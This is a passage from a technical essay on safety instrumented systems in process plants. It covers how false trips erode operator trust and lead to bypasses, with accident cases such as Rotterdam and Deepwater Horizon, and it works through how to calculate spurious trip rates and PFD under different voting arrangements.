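
Studies of drivers disagree too. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received at least one false warning moved over more slowly for a later ambulance or fire engine than drivers who had received only true ones, but two false warnings slowed them no more than one did. In an experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. That paper also cites simulator studies in which compliance stayed about the same at different false alarm rates.

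Hospitals provide the closest thing to a measured effect at work. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital. Only 13 percent of the alarms in intensive care, and 1 percent on the general ward, called for any action. The study compared nurses' response times with the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient's monitors had produced in the previous two hours:

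| Alarms needing no action | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Response time doubled on the ward and tripled in intensive care. But the sample was too small to adjust for workload, and a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may respond more slowly because they are busier.

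Operators meet trips far less often than nurses meet alarms. A function with one real demand in ten years and a false trip every two years acts six times in ten years. If five crews share the shifts, each crew sees about one of those trips. Operators would therefore know the function mostly from what others say about it, a situation the experiments did not test. Operators can also check a trip against other control room instruments, which should weaken the effect, although checking takes time. Foord, in *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing*, recalls that in the first Channel Tunnel fire the operator's instructions began with checking that the alarm was not false. This step helped delay the warning to the train driver, and the accident report recommended dropping it.

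### From distrust to a bypass

Operators can ignore an alarm but not a trip, which acts automatically. An operator who distrusts a trip has to disable it in advance, override it when it blocks a restart, or move the trip point. None of the experiments above measured how willing people are to do any of these.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on patient monitors, covers 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects. In some cases, staff deliberately disabled or avoided alarms because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. Foord describes similar behaviour at a plant handling liquefied natural gas, where an alarm could not sound again until someone reset it by hand. Operators silenced irritating alarms without any formal procedure by deliberately not resetting them.

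False activation is one of several reasons that published lists give for disabling trips. Machine Design's *Defeat the Interlock, Lose a Hand* lists convenience, faster production, false actuation of the switch and unreliable switches. A 2007 CCPS book, quoted in CSB's 2022 report on the Kuraray fire, lists maintenance, troubleshooting, tuning the process, higher production, an intermittent fault and convenience. Of these, only the intermittent fault resembles a spurious trip. Neither list gives frequencies, so they don't show how much bypassing would remain without false trips. A direct test would compare plants' trip counts with their bypass logs, including the reason for each bypass.

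The loss of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010 and killed 11 people, comes closer than any of the process accidents below to a documented case of false activations leading people to disable protection. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified to federal investigators that managers kept the general alarm "inhibited". According to Claims Journal (2010), Williams said they did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says* reports that the fire and gas alarm had been in that state for a year. This is one witness's account, and the alarm would have warned the crew rather than shut down the well.

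Distrust can also come from experience at another plant. Chemical Processing's *Explosion Reveals A Broader Problem*, an anonymous case for readers to solve, describes a reactor being fed with ethylene oxide, a highly reactive gas. The shift supervisor had worked on a similar process where deposits insulated the temperature sensors, and so distrusted the reading. The supervisor let the operator raise the trip point to 400 °F and keep heating, and the reactor exploded. Because the trip function stayed in service, the change would not have appeared in a log of bypasses.

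### Bypasses that stay

The CCPS book gives forgetfulness and shift changes as reasons people fail to remove a bypass. The person who set it may be at home when the repair is finished, and the plant runs just as well without the safety function. CCPS warns in *Temporary Instrumentation and Controls Bypass* that a bypass without consequences can give staff a false sense of security. If a real demand comes once in ten years on average, a crew can leave the function off for a year with about a 90 percent chance that nothing goes wrong.

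*Safety systems were bypassed, rig worker says* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that Williams, a rig worker on the Deepwater Horizon, once took a gas safety valve out of bypass. A superior complained that the valve had been bypassed for five years and asked why Williams had touched it. The testimony does not include the original reason for the bypass. The trade magazine ISHN reports that workers at the Bayer CropScience plant in West Virginia overrode an interlock before the fatal explosion in 2008, and that they had bypassed it in previous operations with managers' knowledge.

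Some functions are left off unintentionally. Foord describes a plant where liquid gas at −160 °C leaked into an ordinary steel pipe, which can become brittle at that temperature. A technician had tested the low-temperature trip and left it in the test position. Staff found the leak just in time. In another case, a power station tested a trip, found that it did not work and did not repair it. The trip failed the same test a year later.

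### The effect on the PFD

A bypassed function fails on every demand, so its PFD is 1. If *b* is the fraction of time that the function spends in bypass, its average over the year is:

effective PFD = (1 − *b*) × PFD + *b*

With a PFD of 0.005 and a bypass for 2 percent of the time, this gives 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02, or about 0.025. The function was in the SIL 2 band and now performs in the SIL 1 band. Two percent of a year is only a week. For the pipeline, which has a real overpressure once in ten years, the result looks like this:

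| Time in bypass per year | Effective PFD | Band | One unprotected overpressure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | SIL 2 | 2,000 years |
| 44 hours (0.5%) | 0.010 | Limit of SIL 2 | 1,000 years |
| 60 hours (0.7%) | 0.012 | SIL 1 | 850 years |
| 175 hours (2%) | 0.025 | SIL 1 | 400 years |
| 876 hours (10%) | 0.10 | Below SIL 1 | 96 years |
| All year | 1 | None | 10 years |

Time in bypass raises the PFD of a more reliable function by a larger factor. If a function with a PFD of 0.0005, in the SIL 3 band, spent one week a year in bypass, its effective PFD would rise to about 0.02, which is in the SIL 1 band. Nearly all the remaining risk would then come from the bypass, and the money spent on better hardware would have almost no benefit.

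The formula assumes that demands are no more likely during a bypass than at other times. That is often optimistic, because crews bypass functions during start-ups and upsets, when the process is least steady. The effective PFD depends on the share of demands that arrive during the bypass. If 10 percent of demands arrive during the 2 percent of the year spent in bypass, the effective PFD is 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1, or just over 0.1, which is too high even for SIL 1.

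Substitute protection during a bypass lowers the average PFD. If a person assigned to watch the pressure would stop nine overpressures in ten, the PFD during the bypass is 0.1 instead of 1. If the bypass is in place 2 percent of the time and demands are spread evenly, the average PFD is 0.0069, which is back within the range for SIL 2. The figure of nine in ten is invented, and a tired operator with other work may do much worse.

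### The furnace at Rotterdam

On August 21, 2017, a furnace tube burst at Esso's refinery in Rotterdam about 50 minutes after operators bypassed the function that would have shut off the burners. The fire consumed more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year.

ErgoS Human Factors Engineering's *Why is the recent ESSO fire investigation important for ergonomics* (2019) summarises the sequence of events. At about 7:30 p.m. a short circuit stopped a compressor, and the dip in voltage stopped a fan on the boiler that recovered heat from six furnaces. Dampers opened to send the hot gas up the stack. The operators could not find the cause but managed to close the dampers. This raised the pressure in the gas system, and all six furnaces tripped. The crew decided to restart them at once to keep the whole unit from shutting down.

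The pump feeding one of the furnaces then stopped on overload. The control room operator did not know that its spare was out for maintenance. The low-flow function correctly shut the furnace down and prevented a restart. At 8:29 p.m. the crew bypassed the function at a local panel, and a minute later the burners were firing with no flow through the tubes. According to *Xylene Column Reboiler Tube Rupture and Major Fire* (Marsh, 2022), the control room was receiving about 250 alarms every ten minutes, more than 60 of them top priority.

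*An Interlock Bypass Bites Again* (2025), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), explains that the company had foreseen this hazard and programmed a start-up bypass that ended automatically after five minutes of low flow. Operators thought five minutes was too short and routinely used the older manual switches, which had no timer, without following the bypass procedure. After the fire, technical staff studied the timers and concluded that five minutes was enough. With the timed bypass, the burners should have shut off again at about 8:35, some 47 minutes before anyone detected the fire.

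Operators used the manual switches for convenience, because they wanted more time, and the bulletin does not mention false trips. However, according to ErgoS, ExxonMobil's own report found that the operators assumed the flow meters were faulty. ErgoS criticises the public investigations for not examining questions such as whether the same alarm had gone off falsely in the weeks before. If it had, Rotterdam would be a good example of the whole chain from false trips to an accident. The available evidence shows only that operators thought a true reading was wrong and had an easy way to act on that belief.

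Other accidents fit the chain even less well. At Kuraray's plant in Texas in 2018, operators disabled a high-pressure interlock while troubleshooting a delay caused by a closed hand valve. They continued the start-up, and the interlock did not open the cooling valve when the pressure rose. At an alumina plant in 1999, according to AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* (2019), staff kept the high-pressure interlock in bypass so that they could push slurry through the equipment before it set solid. They had also disabled relief valves that leaked after earlier openings. A power failure let the pressure build until a vessel exploded, injuring 29 people. The motive for the bypass was production. The leaking valves were the closest thing to a nuisance that staff removed, but nothing indicates that the valves had opened falsely.

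### How an authorised bypass works

Plants can't ban bypasses altogether, because technicians need them to test or repair a function while the process runs, and some functions would otherwise block every start-up. *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management*, by Deshpande, describes the procedure that TOTAL introduced at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. In one example, the level instrument appears to have failed on a gasoline tank whose high-level function closes the filling valve.

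The operator first has to confirm from other evidence that the instrument is wrong and the tank is not full. A history of poor reliability does not count as confirmation, so a crew that distrusts the instrument after five false trips must still check the sixth. If nobody knows the cause of the upset, the procedure forbids a bypass. The operator then looks up what the function protects against and which other safeguards remain, and puts substitute measures in place. In this case, they include checking that the gasoline is going to the right tank, comparing the rise in level with the flow rate, and watching the level until filling ends.

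A shift supervisor authorises the bypass for up to 60 hours. The completed form stays at the control panel, and staff record the bypass in the shift reports and handover books. Extending it requires further authorisation, and after that the plant must provide equivalent protection another way. CCPS's guidelines add a display of every disabled function and a permit system to ensure that each one is restored.

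Each step has a characteristic way of failing:

| Step | How it fails |
|---|---|
| Confirm the fault | The crew assumes that the instrument is wrong, as at Rotterdam |
| Get approval | A switch in the field works without anyone's signature |
| Provide substitute protection | The person who should be watching is busy with other alarms |
| Keep to the time limit | Supervisors renew the bypass as a matter of routine |
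| Record the bypass | Paper copies in different places show different statuses |
| Restore the function | A technician leaves it in the test position |

The Port Arthur refinery found that its paper copies disagreed and replaced them with an electronic form. The procedure's 60-hour time limit is also weak, because 60 hours is 0.7 percent of a year, and a single bypass of that length takes the pipeline's function just outside the SIL 2 band unless the substitute measures work. The 60 hours is also described in the procedure as a "mean time to repair". If repairs took that long on average, many would overrun the limit.

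A more serious gap is that the Port Arthur procedure does not require the risk assessment form when a function has already tripped and is blocking a restart, on the grounds that start-up procedures already require closer monitoring. The Rotterdam crew bypassed a function in that situation. Port Arthur requires operators to remove the bypass as soon as readings are stable, but at Rotterdam the flow never returned. A timer covers this case better than a rule because it restores the function whether or not the crew has noticed the problem.

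### Stricter discipline or fewer false trips

Marsh's first lesson from Rotterdam is that nobody should remove a safety-critical trip except for maintenance or testing, however inconvenient the trip is. The accidents above mostly support this. A lower spurious trip rate would have done little to prevent the bypasses at Kuraray and the alumina plant, because the crews would have had the same reasons to bypass a function that had never tripped falsely. The same is true of Rotterdam, unless earlier false alarms had made the crew distrust the flow meters.

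But telling people to behave better has limited effect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that after intensive-care nurses received a manual on handling alarms, the share of alarms they answered effectively rose from 38.9 to 46.9 percent. They still silenced, delayed, ignored or otherwise mishandled more than half. Strict controls can also block actions that would protect the plant. Kuraray had an emergency valve that could have relieved the reactor's pressure, but its switch was under a locked cap, and operators needed a form and a supervisor's approval to use it. Nobody asked for permission until after the relief system had discharged. CSB concluded that these controls contributed to the accident and told the company to remove them. A plant should therefore make protection hard to switch off without making it hard to switch on.

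The PFD formula can show how much each remedy helps. The pipeline's function can spend 44 hours a year in bypass before it leaves the SIL 2 band. Suppose every spurious trip leads to a bypass while technicians look for the fault. If each bypass lasts 60 hours, the function can have 44 ÷ 60, or about 0.7, spurious trips a year. If each bypass lasts until the next annual proof test, six months away on average, the limit drops to 0.01 a year. Enforcing the time limit therefore reduces bypass time as much as a seventyfold cut in the trip rate would. The share of spurious trips that lead to a bypass is unknown. If it is one in ten, both limits rise tenfold, but the ratio between them stays the same.

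That favours discipline, provided timers and keys enforce it and not just instructions. After the fire, the Rotterdam refinery fitted supervisor keys to all its untimed bypass switches. The AIChE bulletin also advises hazard review teams to ask whether a timer's limit is reasonable. If staff had studied the five-minute limit with the operators before the fire, they could have shown it was long enough or changed it, and then removed the manual switches.

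Bypass timers do not reduce false trips, and a crew that has to justify the same bypass every month will eventually treat the form as a formality. The remedy is to repair or redesign the function. AIChE's bulletin on the alumina explosion notes that safeguards should normally face a real demand less than once a year, and that more frequent activation may point to a fault in the process design. The reasons in the bypass log can help a plant choose a remedy. If a suspect transmitter is the reason for most of a function's bypasses, the function's spurious trip rate needs attention. If the usual reason is start-up, a lower maximum spurious trip rate will not help, and the plant needs a timed bypass that operators have agreed is long enough.

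## Calculating the spurious trip rate of a design

A maximum spurious trip rate can rule out a bad design only if an engineer can estimate the rate before anyone builds the system. The estimate requires a failure rate for each part of the function, the voting rules and the repair times. For the pipeline's function, with the invented data used below, the estimate is about 0.063 spurious trips a year, or one every 16 years, which is within the sample specification's limit of 0.1 a year. The algebra is short and fairly reliable, but the failure rates are much less reliable.

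### What to count

Lundteigen and Rausand add up three contributions for each part of a function. One comes from elements that act by themselves, such as when a transmitter drifts upwards, an output card in the logic solver drops its signal, or an actuator leaks hydraulic fluid and its valve closes.

Dangerous faults that the diagnostics detect also add to the spurious trip rate. A pressure transmitter normally sends a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, and Rausand and Lundteigen (2017) give a signal outside that range as an example of such a fault in their solutions to a set of textbook exercises. The fault is dangerous because the transmitter can no longer report a real overpressure. But if the owner has set the logic solver to close the valves on a bad signal, the fault shuts down the pipeline even when the pressure is normal.

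That setting also affects the PFD. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute behind the PDS method, says in *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* that detected dangerous failures should not count towards the loss of safety if the system automatically goes to a safe state when it detects one. An engineer who leaves them out of the PFD for this reason has to include them in the spurious trip rate.

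The remaining contribution comes from false demands, such as sunlight that sets off a flame detector. The function can respond to a false demand only if it is working, so Lundteigen and Rausand multiply the rate of false demands by 1 − PFD. They usually omit this factor, which changes the result by half a percent when the PFD is 0.005. Voting gives little protection against false demands, because sunlight that reaches one detector may well reach the next.

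### Why the voting rule changes

If any M of N channels can make a function act on a real demand, any M channels acting falsely can trip it. To avoid a spurious trip, at most M − 1 channels can act falsely, so at least N − M + 1 must not. Ye's general rule is that an arrangement that is MooN for safety is (N−M+1)ooN for avoiding spurious trips.

With five sensors voting 2oo5, for example, two false readings cause a trip, so at least four sensors must give no false reading to avoid one. For avoiding false trips, the pipeline's 1oo2 valves therefore become 2oo2, and its 2oo3 transmitters remain 2oo3. In general, an MooN group can tolerate N − M dangerous failures and M − 1 false activations.

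### From one element to M out of N

Let λ be the rate at which one channel falsely signals a trip, and let *T* be the average time from that failure to its repair. A single channel (1oo1) trips the function at the rate λ. In a 1oo2 pair, either channel can trip the function on its own, so the rate is 2λ.

A 2oo2 pair trips spuriously only if both channels are failed at the same time. Each channel fails at rate λ and either may fail first, so first failures occur at rate 2λ. The chance that the other channel fails before a technician repairs the first is about λ*T*, where *T* is the repair time. Multiplying the two gives a spurious trip rate of about 2λ²*T*.

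With 2oo3 voting, any of three channels may fail first, at a combined rate of 3λ. The chance that one of the remaining two fails during the repair time *T* and completes the vote is about 2λ*T*, so the spurious trip rate is 6λ²*T*. For transmitters that fail twice per million hours and take eight hours to repair, this is one spurious trip in about 600,000 years.

That figure is unrealistic because it assumes that the transmitters fail independently. Frost can affect all three on the same night, and a technician can calibrate all three with the same faulty gauge. Engineers usually allow for such common-cause failures with a factor called beta (β), the share of a channel's failures that affect the other channels at the same time. The independent failure rate then falls to (1 − β)λ, and common causes trip the whole group at the rate βλ. With β at 0.1, the transmitters trip the pipeline about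 once in 570 years, roughly a thousand times as often as the independent formula predicts.

Ye's general formula, for M of 2 or more, is:

STR = M × C(N, M) × [(1 − β)λ]ᴹ × *T*ᴹ⁻¹ + βλ

C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M channels out of N. When M is 1, the formula is simply Nλ. Both assume that λ*T* is far below 1, and for these transmitters it is 0.000016. The last column below gives the result for the same transmitters under different voting rules:

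| Voting for safety | Voting to avoid a trip | Spurious trip rate | Trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 1oo1 | λ | 0.018 |
| 1oo2 | 2oo2 | 2λ | 0.035 |
| 2oo2 | 1oo2 | 2(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ | 0.0018 |
| 2oo3 | 2oo3 | 6(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ | 0.0018 |
| 2oo4 | 3oo4 | 12(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ | 0.0018 |

The last three rows agree because βλ is much larger than the independent term, so Ye allows engineers to drop the independent term whenever M is 2 or more. Ye also gives versions for channels with different failure rates, useful when a plant mixes two makes of transmitter. However, those versions still contain a single βλ, and Ye does not specify which channel's λ to use.

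### The total for the pipeline

A trip of the transmitters, the logic solver or the valves stops the flow, so the spurious trip rate of the function is the sum of the three subsystem rates. Suppose each transmitter falsely reads high twice per million hours, the logic solver falsely commands a trip once per million hours, and each valve closes by itself three times per million hours. Beta is 0.1, repairs take eight hours, and detected faults only raise an alarm.

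| Part | Voting | False activations of one element, per million hours | Spurious trips, per million hours | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitters | 2oo3 | 2 | 0.2 | 3% |
| Logic solver | 1oo1 | 1 | 1.0 | 14% |
| Valves | 1oo2 | 3 | 6.0 | 83% |
| Whole function | | | 7.2 | 100% |

A year has 8,760 hours, so 7.2 trips per million hours is about 0.063 trips a year. Some textbooks give the reciprocal instead, the mean time to a spurious failure, which here is about 139,000 hours. If trips occur at random at this rate, the chance of at least one in ten years is about 47 percent.

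Perfect transmitters would reduce the total only from 0.063 to 0.061 a year. Faster repairs would help even less, because *T* appears only in the transmitters' independent term. If every repair took 30 days instead of eight hours, the total would rise by about 0.2 percent. The formulas do not include the interval between proof tests, and Rausand and Lundteigen tell students that changing it will not reduce spurious trips.

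The total does not yet include false demands. Suppose that once in 50 years a technician accidentally closes the valves by applying test pressure to two transmitters at once. This adds 0.02 a year and brings the total to 0.083. The limit of 0.1 allows at most one false demand in about 27 years in all.

Rausand and Lundteigen work through a similar function, with four transmitters voting 2oo4, one logic solver and two valves voting 1oo2. They count detected dangerous faults as causes of trips and get 26.8 trips per million hours. The valves account for about three quarters of that. Most of the rest comes from the logic solver, which contributes 6 through detected faults and only 0.1 through false activations. For this function, how the logic solver is set to respond to its own faults affects the trip rate far more than the quality of the transmitters does.

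By their figures, common causes account for close to 100 percent of the transmitters' spurious trip rate but only about 2 percent of the whole function's, because one valve or one logic solver can cause a trip alone. Their conclusion that an engineer could ignore independent failures therefore holds for the transmitters but not for the function. Counting only common causes works for groups in which M is at least 2, but greatly underestimates the rate for the others.

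### Three methods for the same pipeline

Lundteigen and Rausand compare the formulas in Rausand's textbook with those of the PDS method and ISA-TR84.00.02. The table below shows the results of applying all three sets of formulas, and Ye's formula, to the pipeline. The last column assumes that the diagnostics also detect 2 dangerous faults per million hours in each transmitter and 1 in the logic solver, and that the owner has set the system to trip on them. All the other rates are per million hours.

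| Method | Transmitters | Logic solver | Valves | Trips a year | Trips a year with detected faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.2 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 0.060 | 0.071 |
| Ye | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.063 | 0.074 |
| PDS | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| ISA | 0.2 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 0.066 | 0.076 |

The methods give different rates for the valves because they treat common causes differently in a 1oo2 pair. A cause that closes both valves adds two closures to the data but stops the flow only once, so the textbook subtracts the overlap, βλ, from 2λ to get (2 − β)λ. PDS ignores the overlap and uses 2λ, as Ye does. The ISA formula adds βλ to 2λ, which counts the shared failures again.

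Lundteigen and Rausand are inconsistent on this point. On another slide they use Nλ for any 1ooN group and call it slightly odd that common causes would reduce the spurious trip rate. But the reduction makes sense if the rate for each valve is fixed, because the more often the two valves close together, the fewer separate trips they cause. Using 2λ is cautious, and here it overestimates the rate by only 5 percent.

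For the transmitters, the PDS result is twice the others because PDS multiplies beta by a configuration factor. The ordinary beta model assumes that a common cause always hits every channel, whereas PDS defines beta for a pair of channels and allows a cause to hit only two of three. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a summary of university lectures, lists the factors as 0.5 for all three channels failing together and 2.0 for at least two of three. The second factor follows from the first. If half of the events that hit a given pair also hit the third channel, the other half hit only that pair. There are three possible pairs, so the total is 3 × 0.5 for events that hit exactly two channels, plus 0.5 for events that hit all three, or 2.0.

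Ye quotes the PDS formula as βλ, without this factor, but Vatn includes it, as do Lundteigen and Rausand. An engineer who uses Ye's version would therefore get half the PDS rate for 2oo3 transmitters. The gap is wider for 2oo4 voting, where the factor is 2.8.

The methods differ most in how they treat detected dangerous faults. PDS leaves them out of the spurious trip rate. The ISA formula adds them to each channel's false activations, and Ye does the same if the design trips on them. The textbook assumes that the group trips only when detected faults leave too few working channels to respond to a demand, which for 1oo2 transmitters means that both have detected faults. For a 1oo2 pair with the transmitter data above, the textbook and PDS both give 4.0 trips per million hours, while the ISA formula gives 8.4.

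Each answer is correct for a different way of programming the logic solver. The ISA approach fits a program that treats a bad signal as a vote to trip, so that one faulty transmitter in a 1oo2 pair stops the flow. The textbook approach fits a program that ignores the faulty transmitter and relies on the other. The engineer should find out how the program handles a bad signal before choosing a formula.

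The methods also use different failure data. The PDS handbook, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010), counts a failure as safe only if it could cause a spurious trip. It interprets the older wording of IEC 61508 as also including failures with no important effect, such as a minor oil leak from an actuator. Using a "safe" failure rate compiled under that wording would therefore overestimate the spurious trip rate. PDS also separates out false activations that the diagnostics catch before they cause a trip, and Vatn's version of the formula uses only those that the diagnostics miss.

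Ye found that the ISA formula for 2oo4 voting does not account for the fact that 2oo4 for safety becomes 3oo4 for avoiding trips. Two false readings cause a trip under 2oo4, but an engineer who forgot to convert the rule would calculate the rate of three at once. With the transmitter data above, this would make the independent term about 70,000 times too small. The correct term is only about 0.0003 trips per million hours, compared with 0.2 from common causes, so the mistake changes the total for the transmitters by less than 0.2 percent. It would matter more in a system with very low beta or very slow repairs.

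*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) identifies weaknesses in the earlier formulas and replaces them with ones based on how an element's failure propagates through the system. *Spurious activation and operational integrity evaluation of redundant safety instrumented systems* (Qi, Kan and colleagues, 2020) works out the scenarios that can lead to a trip, then derives formulas for any voting arrangement. It finds that common causes account for most of the spurious trip rate in sensors and logic solvers. This is true of the pipeline's transmitters but not of its valves, because either valve can stop the flow alone.

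For the pipeline, however, the choice between the simpler methods changes the calculated spurious trip rate by only about 10 percent if detected faults raise an alarm and by less than 20 percent if they cause a trip, differences much smaller than the uncertainty in the data.

### When to use a Markov model

A Markov model lists every state a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. *Safety Instrumented Systems*, an ISA textbook, describes the usual equations as algebraic simplifications of such models. The full model is worth using when a simplification no longer holds.

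The simple formula leaves out any effect that dangerous failures and spurious trips have on each other. For example, a valve that has seized open cannot close by itself, so a pair with one seized valve has only half the normal spurious trip rate. A Markov model includes this effect by weighting the trip rate in each state by the share of time the system spends there. In Rausand and Lundteigen's model of a 1oo2 fire pump system, both pumps are healthy 99.1 percent of the time, and one has a hidden dangerous fault 0.9 percent of the time. The model gives 1.99 spurious activations per million hours and the simple formula gives 2.00, so the model is not worth the effort for a plain pair like this.

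A Markov model is more useful when the system changes its behaviour after a fault. The pipeline's specification lets the flow continue for 72 hours after the diagnostics find a faulty transmitter and then requires a shutdown. During those hours the other two transmitters may vote 1oo2 or 2oo2, depending on the program, and none of the formulas above covers the deadline. Three transmitters, each with 2 detected faults per million hours, produce roughly 6 such deadlines per million hours. If technicians miss one in 20, the rule causes about 0.3 shutdowns per million hours, more than the 0.2 that the formula gives for the transmitters.

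A Markov model is also worth using when repairs take a long time, technicians are in short supply, or repair times differ between faults. Vatn's method needs a separate state diagram for spurious trips. The computer steps through the interval between proof tests, works out the chance of the system being in each state, and averages the rate of moving from a working state to a tripped one. The extra detail is useful only if the engineer has some basis for the extra rates the model needs.

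### The evidence for a valve's failure rate

The valves account for 83 percent of the pipeline's spurious trips, so the result depends mainly on how often a valve closes by itself. *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives a rate of 2.0 safe failures per million hours for shutdown valves on oil and gas platforms and plants. With that figure instead of 3, the pipeline would have 0.046 spurious trips a year.

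The rate of hidden dangerous failures for the same valves is much better documented. It is 2.3 per million hours, based on 248 recorded failures among 1,846 valves, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 2.1 to 2.6. The entry for the valves gives neither a failure count nor an interval for the safe failure rate. For some equipment, Ottermo and colleagues also used the OREDA database to help divide failures between safe and dangerous. A safe failure rate obtained this way depends on how well the division fits the valves in question.

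Even the well-documented rate of hidden dangerous failures ranges from 1.1 to 6.9 per million hours across individual facilities, although some of those figures are based on only a few failures. If the rate of spurious closures varies as much, an industry average is a poor estimate for a particular pipeline.

The equipment boundary in the valve data includes the actuator but excludes the solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that controls the actuator's air or hydraulic supply. In a design that closes on loss of power, a burnt-out solenoid coil closes the main valve and stops the flow. Entering only 2.0 for the valve therefore leaves this cause of spurious trips out of the calculation.

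### Beta values borrowed from dangerous failures

Most published beta values describe dangerous failures, but spurious trips can have different causes. In Rausand and Lundteigen's example, a valve closes falsely because hydraulic fluid leaks from its actuator, but sticks open because of corrosion or debris. Two valves could share a hydraulic supply but have quite different amounts of corrosion. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore use separate betas for false activations and detected dangerous faults, and warn that the IEC 61508 checklist for estimating beta may not suit false activations.

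Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) did field work for *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* that could have supplied better values. They reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations with staff from each site. They suggest a beta of 12 percent for shutdown valves and 15 percent for process transmitters, compared with 5 and 6 percent in the earlier PDS data handbook. But they calculated these values only from dangerous failures that the diagnostics had not detected. They also found safe failures and recognised that these could have common causes, but left them out to concentrate on failures that reduce safety.

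A master's thesis, *Spurious activations of safety-instrumented systems* (2015), identifies beta as the largest contributor to trips from safe failures and proposes a method for determining it. The effect of an error in beta depends on the voting. Raising the transmitters' beta from 0.1 to 0.15 increases their spurious trip rate by half but adds only 1.4 percent to the pipeline's total. If the valves also needed two votes to close, common causes would account for about a third of a much smaller total, and the single logic solver for nearly all the rest.

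### Mistakes by people and programmers

The formulas model random equipment failures. They have no separate term for mistakes such as working on the wrong transmitter, installing a flame detector where the evening sun reaches it, or programming the wrong trip point. The 2010 PDS handbook calls such failures systematic. Under IEC 61508, engineers should prevent them through good procedures but need not include them in the calculation.

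Failure rates from field data already include some human errors. For example, if maintenance staff log a false trip after a bad calibration as a transmitter failure, the error is counted in the transmitter's failure rate. Manufacturers' figures are calculated for ideal conditions and usually leave such errors out, so an engineer who uses them will miss these trips without a separate allowance for human error. Adding that allowance to field data may count some trips twice.

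Logic errors are harder to include in the calculation, because the same program runs every day and may trip only under a rare combination of conditions. In *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation of nuclear instrumentation*, Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman regard such design issues as difficult to analyse and a high risk for safety. They use model checking, a mathematical method that can examine a control design exhaustively, to look for ways it could act without good reason. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) proposes analysing the safety system's actual program instead of a simplified model, which can show whether the program votes 2oo3 as drawn. Neither method gives a number of trips per year, so the aim is to find and correct design errors before start-up.

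### Predicted and observed rates

Published comparisons of a function's calculated spurious trip rate with the trips a plant later counted are hard to find. The nearest evidence concerns equipment failure rates in general. Hauge and colleagues wrote in the 2010 handbook that predictions based on near-perfect operating conditions often give failure rates a tenth or less of those observed in operation. They attributed manufacturers' exaggerated claims partly to the omission of systematic failures and partly to wrong classifications and optimistic assumptions about diagnostics. They were concerned about overstated safety, but a manufacturer's rate for false activations can be too low for the same reasons.

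If every failure rate used in the pipeline example were ten times too low, the function would trip falsely 0.63 times a year, or about once every 19 months. The specification allows one trip in ten years. Choosing a different published formula changes the result far less.

An engineer can also work backwards from the limit to find how much error in the assumed valve rate the design can tolerate. The limit allows 11.4 trips per million hours. The transmitters and logic solver account for 1.2 of these, which leaves about 10.2 for the two valves, or 5.1 each, if there are no false demands. The design therefore meets the limit as long as each valve closes by itself less than once in about 22 years. The assumed rate of 3 per million hours is once in 38 years, so the valves could close by themselves 1.7 times as often as assumed before the function exceeded its limit. That margin might be enough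 if the assumed rate comes from records of similar valves in similar service. If it comes only from a manufacturer's certificate that could be wrong by a factor of ten, the engineer cannot yet claim that the design complies.

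## Designing for both the safety target and the ceiling

A designer has to meet the SIL and the maximum spurious trip rate with the same equipment. Some choices lower the PFD but raise the spurious trip rate, or the reverse. Others lower both, but they cost money, reduce throughput or lengthen response time.

### Voting

Suppose each pressure transmitter on the pipeline has one undetected dangerous failure per million hours, technicians test it once a year, and beta is 0.1. A failure stays hidden for half a year on average, so the PFD of a single transmitter is λτ/2, where λ is the rate of these failures and τ is the time between tests. That gives 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044.

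Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, extend this to any voting rule. An MooN group can no longer act once *k* = N − M + 1 of its channels have failed. Adding up all the ways that can happen, plus the common causes, gives:

PFD = C(N, *k*) × [(1 − β)λτ]ᵏ ÷ (*k* + 1) + βλτ ÷ 2

Without redundancy (*k* = 1), the PFD is Nλτ/2. The table lists these PFDs alongside the spurious trip rates calculated earlier for transmitters that falsely read high twice per million hours.

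| Voting | PFD | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 0.0044 | 0.018 |
| 1oo2 | 0.00046 | 0.035 |
| 2oo2 | 0.0088 | 0.0018 |
| 2oo3 | 0.00050 | 0.0018 |

The 1oo2 and 2oo2 groups contain the same two transmitters, but 2oo2 trips only when both agree. This cuts spurious trips to a twentieth of the 1oo2 rate and makes the PFD 19 times higher. Changing M alone therefore trades one kind of failure for the other, while adding a transmitter can reduce both. A 2oo3 group has about a ninth of a single transmitter's PFD and a tenth of its spurious trips. Its PFD is 9 percent higher than that of 1oo2, but it has a twentieth of the spurious trips. Qi and colleagues also found arrangements that lower both figures for sensors, logic solvers and valves.

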